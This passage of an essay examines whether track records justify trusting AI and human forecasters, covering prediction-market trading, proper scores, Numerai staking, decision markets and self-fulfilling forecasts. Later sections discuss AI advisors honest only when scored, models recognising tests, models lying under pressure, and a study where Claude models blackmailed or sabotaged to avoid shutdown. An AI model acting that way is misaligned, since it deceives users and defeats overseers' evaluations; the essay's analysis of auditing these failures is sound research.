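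A few very large wins may explain this. Cheng and colleagues report each model's average return per bet divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which implies a standard deviation of several hundred percent for the four models with the best returns and around 100% for the other three. The top four must have won some bets at very long odds, and the study's timeline shows single wins of more than 1,000%. Even if all 5,100 bets had been independent, MiMo's profit would have been only about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and Gemini's about 0.7, so it is unclear whether either model would make money in the long run. Their returns also shrank when Cheng and colleagues raised the stakes towards $1,000, because larger orders used up the best offers.

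Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a much larger study with similar results, Joshua Della Vedova's analysis of 222 million trades by people and automated traders. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money overall, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Among human traders, picking the right side and getting a good price were almost unrelated. Automated traders bought earlier, on average more than eight days before the outcome, compared with about three days for casual traders. They also used *limit orders*, setting a price and waiting for someone to accept it, instead of paying whatever price was on offer.

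Della Vedova concludes that profit comes from execution, not forecasting. That goes a little far, because his accuracy measure gives full credit for buying at 85 cents when the answer is already nearly certain. Buying at 50 cents before the price rises counts as good execution, although it may take more foresight than buying at 85. The study shows convincingly that frequently picking winners is not enough to make money, but it doesn't show that accurate probability estimates are useless to a trader.

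In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of bet size by holding an AI agent's forecasts fixed. They took 58 past bets that the agent had expected to be profitable and calculated the return under different bet-sizing rules.

| Betting rule | Return |
|---|---|
| $10 on every bet | −10.7% |
| Stakes proportional to the agent's expected advantage | −55.5% |
| $10 on the 42 bets that passed risk checks | −4.7% |
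| The same 42 bets, with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly amount | +15.9% |

The second rule did worst because it put the most money on the forecasts that differed most from the market, and many of those were confident mistakes. The agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%, yet one rule still made $131 on 42 bets. Luck may explain that profit, but the differences between the rules' results can't come from accuracy. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a model to forecast more accurately reduced its trading returns, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

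Profit also depends on the competition. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates what a trader would have earned by trusting FiveThirtyEight's election model and betting against Kalshi's prices. The return was 58 cents per dollar on House districts, where Kalshi's contracts were six days old and few people traded them, and 5 cents on Senate races. No election model made a profit on the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. A weighting scheme based on returns would therefore favour forecasters who work where the competition is weakest.

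Better betting rules can restore some of the link between accuracy and profit. Gu and colleagues' strategy turns an advantage in accuracy into expected profit when a market is liquid enough. When they gave an AI agent real money to trade on Kalshi for a month, it made a profit. They treat this as a test of feasibility, since a month is too short to measure the agent's skill.

### Scoring the forecasts instead

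Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) avoid these problems in *Foresight Arena* by having AI agents state probabilities without trading. They argue that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. For example, an agent with good probabilities can lose money by trading at the wrong moment.

Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Every agent submits its forecasts in coded form before a deadline and reveals them afterwards, which prevents agents from copying one another or changing their answers. A program on a public blockchain calculates the scores, so anyone can check them.

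Each agent receives a Brier score and an *Alpha Score*, which is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. Suppose the market price is 0.60, the agent says 0.80 and the event happens. The market's Brier score is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent's Alpha Score is +0.12. An agent that copies the price always gets zero. Honest reporting is still the best strategy.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also work out how many questions it takes to detect a true average advantage over the market, with an 80% chance of success:

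number of questions ≈ 0.139 / (advantage)².

An advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions to detect, 0.01 takes about 1,400, and 0.005 takes nearly 5,600. The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, that the odds are close to even, and that the agent's forecast typically differs from the market's by 0.15.

They tested five language models on about 350 questions between January and April 2026.

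| Model | Alpha Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 | 0.0037 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 | 0.0035 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.0077 | 0.0038 |

No model beat the market by a statistically significant margin. If Claude's true advantage were 0.0049, confirming it would take about 5,800 questions, or roughly five years at this pace. Proper scores remove the effects of bet size and timing, but they are still imprecise when the record is short.

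These five models also traded in Prediction Arena, although the version of Grok may have been different. GLM kept the most money on Kalshi but had the worst forecasts in Foresight Arena, so someone choosing among these models would have put it first or last depending on which record they used. The models' rankings in the two experiments had a correlation of −0.1. However, the questions differed, since one experiment was mostly about the weather and the other covered politics, crypto and sports. Many of the gaps between models are also small enough to be luck.

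### Whether winning traders keep winning

People and automated programs have traded on Polymarket for much longer than any of these models. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, found that 69% of about 1.5 million accounts had lost money. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Skill could produce this concentration, but so could luck combined with very large bets, so a better test of skill is whether the same traders keep winning.

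Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. They compared each account's results with what it would have earned if the direction of its trades had been random. Digital Today reports that they classified 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners, a group that overlapped by only 12% with the highest earners. About 60% of the traders they classified as lucky winners later lost money. Anyone who picked advisors from the highest earners would therefore have chosen mostly traders who had not shown skill.

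The skilled group's record was more durable. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that 44% of these traders still qualified as skilled on data not used to select them. This is far above 3%, although the fairest comparison would be with equally active accounts. The test also doesn't show where the skill comes from. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), it may come from reading injury news quickly, building better statistical models or, in some cases, having private information.

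Other studies find less persistence. Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance persisted modestly, but warned that this might reflect which traders stayed in the sample, as could happen if losing traders tend to quit. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) used contracts on whether the same event will happen by each of several dates to distinguish profits earned by predicting *whether* something would happen from those earned by predicting *when*. It estimates that almost no accounts were skilled at predicting whether, and that 1.4% to 3.8% were skilled at predicting when. Of the accounts that did significantly well on timing in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% did so again in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. A trader can therefore have a lasting advantage that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an event will happen at all.

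Jia and Sun looked at shorter periods, using 1,101 accounts they chose for their good records. An account that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next. Much of this link came from accounts whose profit in the first week was exactly zero. Without those cases, knowing one week's result improved the Brier score of predictions for the next only from 0.248 to 0.246.

Twenty real-money purchases copying these traders, at about $1 each, lost $3.04 in total. In 13 of the 20, the copier paid more than the original trader, usually because the price had moved by about a cent. A larger simulated test gained 44 units on 693 spent, but a single bet on the cryptocurrency Ether earned 56, and the other bets lost 12 overall. Both tests lasted less than two weeks, so they are weak evidence about the traders' skill, but they show that a follower may not get the returns that made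 a trader attractive.

Related bets also make these records harder to interpret. In simulations by Jia and Sun, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the accounts labelled skilled had no skill when the test treated related events as independent. A test that allowed for the connections reduced this share to under 1%.

Markets are also slow to remove people who keep making the same mistake. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that buyers of cheap contracts on unlikely events lose money on Polymarket at every level of experience. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found the same pattern in Kalshi prices, using data on more than 300,000 contracts. Real traders, unlike those in the theorems on market selection, can top up their accounts from their wages, and new traders keep arriving, so mistaken beliefs can keep affecting prices.

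### Weighting models by money staked

The hedge fund Numerai weights predictive models by the amount staked on them. Outside data scientists submit their own models' predictions of stock returns and may stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on them. Numerai combines the predictions into a Stake-Weighted Meta Model, which guides the fund's trading. Numerai scores models without a stake in the same way as the others, but gives them zero weight.

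Each submission receives two main scores. One measures how well its predictions correlate with stock returns over the next 20 business days. The other measures how much it contributes to the Meta Model, so a model that only repeats the others' predictions should earn little. This second score resembles the contribution weights that researchers have tried on human panels.

Good scores earn more NMR, while bad ones cause Numerai to "burn" part of the stake. Numerai explains that burning destroys the tokens permanently, whereas in the self-financed wagering schemes described earlier, the losers' money pays the winners. In Signals, one of its tournaments, Numerai calculates the payout as

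stake × payout factor × (correlation score + 2 × contribution score),

and limits it to 5% of the stake per round in either direction. The payout factor shrinks once the total amount staked passes a threshold.

These limits make the weights respond slowly to performance. Suppose two models have 10% and 90% of the total stake, and all gains stay in the stake. If the model with 10% earned the maximum 5% every round and the other lost 5%, the first would need 22 rounds to catch up. Its owner could catch up immediately by buying and staking more NMR.

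Owners can also prevent performance from changing their stake. Numerai's *Staking*, a guide to its cryptocurrency tournament, describes how owners can either let their stake compound or keep it constant from round to round. A model's weight therefore depends on its owner's wealth, confidence and willingness to hold NMR, as well as on its record. Stakes may still be informative, since owners know things about their models that past scores don't reveal, such as whether they have recently fixed a fault.

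Numerai does not seem to have published a comparison between its stake-weighted model and an equally weighted average of the same submissions. It should have the data for one, because it scores staked and unstaked models alike. The comparison would show whether owners can tell which of their models are good. Numerai advises newcomers to stake little or nothing until they have seen live scores, because it is easy to build a model that does well only on past data.

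## From accurate forecasts to trustworthy advice

A track record covers only scored questions, even if it is long and reflects skill rather than luck, copying or clever bet sizing. People also want advice on questions that will never be scored, and on decisions with far higher stakes than the questions in the record.

### Two advisors with the same record

Advisors with identical records get identical weights, even if they behave differently on unscored questions. Suppose two AI models have the same record, but one is just as careful on unscored questions while the other recommends its developer's products whenever nobody can check the advice. A longer record wouldn't tell them apart, because they would answer any further scored questions identically too.

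This is the ordinary problem of induction, and it rarely causes trouble in daily life. A kitchen scale that has correctly weighed a hundred objects of known weight could in principle get the first unknown one wrong, but people trust it because it works the same way whether or not they know the answer. Many forecasting models are similar. For example, a rainfall model does the same calculation for a field with a rain gauge as for a field without one. If people also choose the scored questions at random, they can quantify their confidence. An advisor that misbehaved on 1% of all questions would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 random checks.

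That calculation fails if the advisor can tell which questions people will score, and language models can sometimes recognise a test. Paleka and colleagues describe a harmless case, in which testers in 2025 ask a model a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody in 2025 could have graded a "yes", and a model that knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is "no". In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. Answering them correctly improves a model's record, but the same inference doesn't help with real questions about the future.

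An advisor that could gain from misusing its influence is a bigger worry, because it has a reason to behave well until its weight is large. Suppose people will consult it on 1,000 more questions, and each consultation is worth one unit to its owner. A deception that brings the owner more than 1,000 units is then worthwhile even if nobody consults the advisor again.

A good record can raise the probability that an advisor is an opportunist, meaning one that is accurate but honest only when someone is scoring it. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 60 are mediocre, 35 are accurate and honest, and five are opportunists. Selecting for a long, accurate record eliminates the 60 mediocre candidates, which raises the opportunists' share from 5% to 12.5%. The ratio of honest to opportunistic candidates among the accurate ones remains seven to one.

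Those proportions are invented, but some evidence suggests that accuracy and honesty are separate qualities in language models. *The MASK Benchmark* (Lee, Yue and Hendrycks, 2025) measured whether models say what they believe, separately from whether their beliefs are correct. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and requests for forecasts don't normally involve pressure to lie. If the pattern still holds, though, choosing models by accuracy neither raises nor lowers their average honesty.

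People's track records can also be uninformative about their unscored beliefs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast near-term events and long-term threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that participants' short-run accuracy had no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. Weighting them by accuracy would therefore have left the group's estimate of that risk roughly unchanged. The test was weak, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Simple rules did well on these questions, so the scores may not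 have separated the skilled forecasters from the others very well.

### One question worth more than all the others

An honest advisor can also do great damage if some questions matter much more than others. Suppose two advisors, A and B, answer 1,000 questions worth one unit each, always with full confidence. A gets them all right, and B gets 30 wrong. The loss on each question is its value multiplied by the distance between the combined forecast and the outcome. With the standard learning rate for two advisors and 1,000 questions, the Hedge algorithm ends up giving A 90% of the weight. If the next question is worth 10,000 units and A gets it wrong, the loss is at least 9,000 units.

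| Method | Loss on the 1,000 small questions | Loss on the large question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Follow B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Hedge | 8 | 9,030 | 9,040 |
| Hedge, with no weight above 60% | 12 | 6,000 | 6,010 |
| Equal weights | 15 | 5,000 | 5,015 |

Hedge's regret is about 9,000 units, although its guarantee still holds. For losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound for two advisors and 1,001 questions is √((1,001 × ln 2)/2), or about 18.6. The largest stake here is 10,000, so we divide every loss by 10,000 to fit that range, then multiply the bound by 10,000 to get about 186,000 in the original units. But getting every question wrong would lose only 11,000 units, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible result.

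A finer version of the proof uses each question's own stake instead of the largest one:

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/8) × (sum of the squared stakes).

With the best learning rate η, this comes to about 5,900, which is below 11,000. But that rate is so low that B's 30 errors would raise A's weight only from 50% to 50.2%. The guarantee becomes meaningful because the algorithm almost ignores the record on small questions. Whoever sets η also has to know beforehand that a large question is coming.

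Scoring by stakes, so that errors on important questions count for more, makes sense if such questions come up regularly, but it cannot help with the first one. It also makes the record much shorter in effect. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the squared sum of the stakes divided by the sum of their squares, gives 1.2 for these 1,001 questions, so the score would depend almost entirely on a single answer.

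Capping A's weight at 60% adds about four units of loss on the small questions and removes about 3,000 on the large one. If A had been right on the large question and B wrong, the cap would have added about 3,000 units. With this kind of loss, the cap reduces the average loss only if A is more likely to be wrong than right when the two disagree. Caps are easier to justify when harm grows faster than the size of the loss, as it does for a firm that could go bankrupt. With squared losses, a 60% cap does better than a 90% weight whenever A's chance of being right is below 75%. Someone who trusts A on small questions but doubts that its skill extends to large ones could cap its weight only on the large ones.

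A cap also reduces what a dishonest advisor can gain from a single deception, but only if the decision changes gradually with the weights. If people do whatever the weighted majority recommends, an advisor with 60% of the weight has as much control as one with 90%.

### When people see only the chosen action's outcome

In the cases discussed so far, the outcome eventually showed which advisor was right. Advice about what to do is harder to score, because people see only the result of the action they take.

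In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that even a proper scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts when the forecasts are used to choose an action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. One prediction market puts developer A's chance at 60%, and another puts developer B's at 80%. The manager will hire the developer with the higher final figure and cancel the other market. An expert believes the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B, and earns money by making a market's forecast more accurate.

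An honest expert would raise A's figure to 70% and leave B's alone. The manager would then hire B, and the expert would earn nothing, because the market's figure for B was already right. But if the expert also lowers B's figure to 65%, the manager hires A. Under the Brier score, the expert expects to gain (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01, for correcting A's figure. The false report about B isn't penalized, because nobody finds out how B would have done. The manager has hired a developer who is 10 percentage points less likely than B to finish on time.

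Chen and colleagues address this by choosing an option at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing the expert's score by the chosen option's probability. The table shows what the expert would receive for correcting A's figure.

| Chance of hiring A | Payment if A finishes on time | Payment if A is late | Expected payment overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.14 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| 5% | +1.40 | −2.60 | 0.01 |
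| 1% | +7.00 | −13.00 | 0.01 |

The expected payment is the same in every row, so the expert no longer gains by influencing the choice. With a 5% chance of hiring A, the manager gives up only half a percentage point in the average chance of finishing on time. But the payments grow as the chance shrinks. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly best in such a market only if every action has some chance of being chosen, and that the manager's worst possible payout grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same drawbacks: rewards vary widely, and the decision maker must sometimes choose an action that is forecast to be worse. This makes the remedy least usable for the decisions where advice matters most. A hiring manager might accept these drawbacks, but a surgeon choosing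 between operations probably could not.

The proof also assumes that experts care only about their payments and don't plan beyond their current prediction. An expert who was friends with A would have another reason to lie about B.

In a later article, Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder discuss asking one expert simply to recommend an action instead. If the manager pays a bonus when the project finishes on time, an expert with these beliefs does best by recommending B. This aligns the expert's interests with the manager's, but it produces a less useful record, because an advisor whose recommendations succeed 80% of the time looks good even if the rejected options would have succeeded 95% of the time.

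### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also affect the event itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is *p*, the true probability becomes

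p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling because the formula's last term is zero for each of them. The table shows the formula's results for these forecasts and two others.

| Published probability of a run | True probability after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
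| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI maximizing its expected score would announce that a run was certain. Its forecast would be slightly inaccurate and would cause a run that an honest forecast of 10% would probably have avoided. Its record would still look excellent, because near-certain events are easy to forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never equals the probability that results from it. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a proper score that brings the two as close together as desired, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a score has to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary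 Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of scoring rules that avoids it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

For a real AI model, the problem arises when training rewards it for the combined effect of its forecast and the event that follows. If the developer instead treats past outcomes as fixed and repeatedly retrains the model to match them, the forecasts move towards one of the self-fulfilling values. In the bank example, a model that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Its forecasts are then honest, but what happens to the bank depends on the model's starting forecast.

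How evenly weight is spread among advisors also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader in a prediction market has only a small influence on the price, the market's forecast is close to self-fulfilling. Each trader then has little power to change events, so each does best by forecasting them. Performance weighting weakens this protection whenever it concentrates influence on the advisor with the best record.

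Sometimes no forecast can be correct because people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of policymakers who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this simplified example, distancing always keeps cases low, and without it cases are always high. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, while a forecast of one half or less leads to many. Forecasting cases separately for each policy solves the problem, because a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers do.

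Separate forecasts have a correct answer, but Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores still don't reliably elicit it. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and another only 10% of the time. An honest forecaster leads people to choose the better policy and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better policy has only a 5% chance, people choose the other one, and an honest forecast of 10% for that policy earns a better expected score of 0.09. Weighting advisors by such scores would favour those who steer people towards policies that predictably fail.

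### From tests to other conditions

These theoretical problems would matter less if good results on tests usually carried over to other conditions. The most direct evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied conduct instead of forecasting. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, placed the company's AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

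They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on automated audits that covered a broader range of situations.

Training on a different set of examples, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. It improved the test score as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. These two versions of Claude are a real example of advisors that get nearly the same score on one test but behave differently elsewhere, and anyone who had seen only the test scores would have trusted them equally.

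Kutasov and colleagues also found that a change of setting could greatly affect how a model behaved. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not prevent misbehaviour once a model could act by itself. In a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

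This evidence comes from one company's audits of its own models, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Still, good test results carried over in one case but not in another because the training differed, so it is hard to give a general rate at which they carry over.

Paleka and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks cover too narrow a range of questions to show whether a model has general forecasting ability. In the version of ForecastBench they examined, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A model could earn a high weight by extrapolating conflict statistics, without being especially good at forecasting elections or medical outcomes.

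An average score can also hide which kinds of events a model predicts well. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but gives every other event a 50% chance, for an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but scores 0.15 on the rest, where always answering 50% would score 0.25, so its average is about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better record, although someone worried about rare disasters should consult the first.

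A single event can decide many answers at once, so a record from one period is limited evidence about the next. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, before the 2024 US election, assumes that one side will win and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each question has a 90% chance of "yes" if that side wins and 10% if it loses. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The gambler says 90% each time and averages 0.09 after a win or 0.73 after a loss. Adding more questions about 2025 doesn't reduce the gambler's 50% chance of an excellent record, because all of them depend on the same election. The remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing such flaws would make AI forecasters look less accurate.

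The widest gap may be between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) agree that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Track records come mostly from checkable tasks, so if the gap grows, they would become a worse guide to the quality of a model's open-ended advice.

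This result is early, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. It also concerns how well AI does in general, whereas the weights depend on how models compare with each other. The model with the best record on checkable tasks could still be the best choice for open-ended ones, even if its advice there is much less reliable than people would expect from its record. In that case, people would be too confident in the combined advice even though the weights were right.

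### Evidence besides the record

Even when nobody can score an advisor's forecasts, we can check whether they are consistent with one another. An advisor that gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening has made a mistake, whatever the outcome. Changing the forecasts to 52.5% and 47.5% would lower the sum of its two Brier scores by 0.011 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues note that the models they knew of in 2025 were not very consistent, so such checks can find real errors, though they can't detect an advisor that tells a consistent lie.

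An advisor's written reasoning can show whether its success is likely to extend to new questions, for instance by revealing that it relied on a market price. It can also reveal motives. In the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, models that chose blackmail often wrote that they needed to prevent their own shutdown to achieve their goal. But written reasoning may leave out what actually determined the answer, so reassuring reasoning is weaker evidence than alarming reasoning.

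Audits on surprise questions make it harder for an advisor to save its good behaviour for tests. They work best when the questions look just like ordinary requests and the advisor can't know which answers someone will check. They are less effective against rare misconduct. An advisor that misbehaves on one question in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing 300 random checks. If misconduct is most likely on high-stakes questions, people should check those more often, though an invented one may be easy to recognise as a test.

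It also helps to know how a developer trained the advisor. Kutasov and colleagues found that high scores mean less if the developer trained it on cases like the test. Earlier training can matter too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a *Model Spec*, a description of how a model should behave, before the usual training in good conduct. Models trained on documents about different specs could adopt different values even when their later training in good conduct was identical. Users usually have to rely on developers for such information. If they can get it, they can use it to choose an advisor's starting weight and to decide how much influence it should have on a decision much larger than any in its record.
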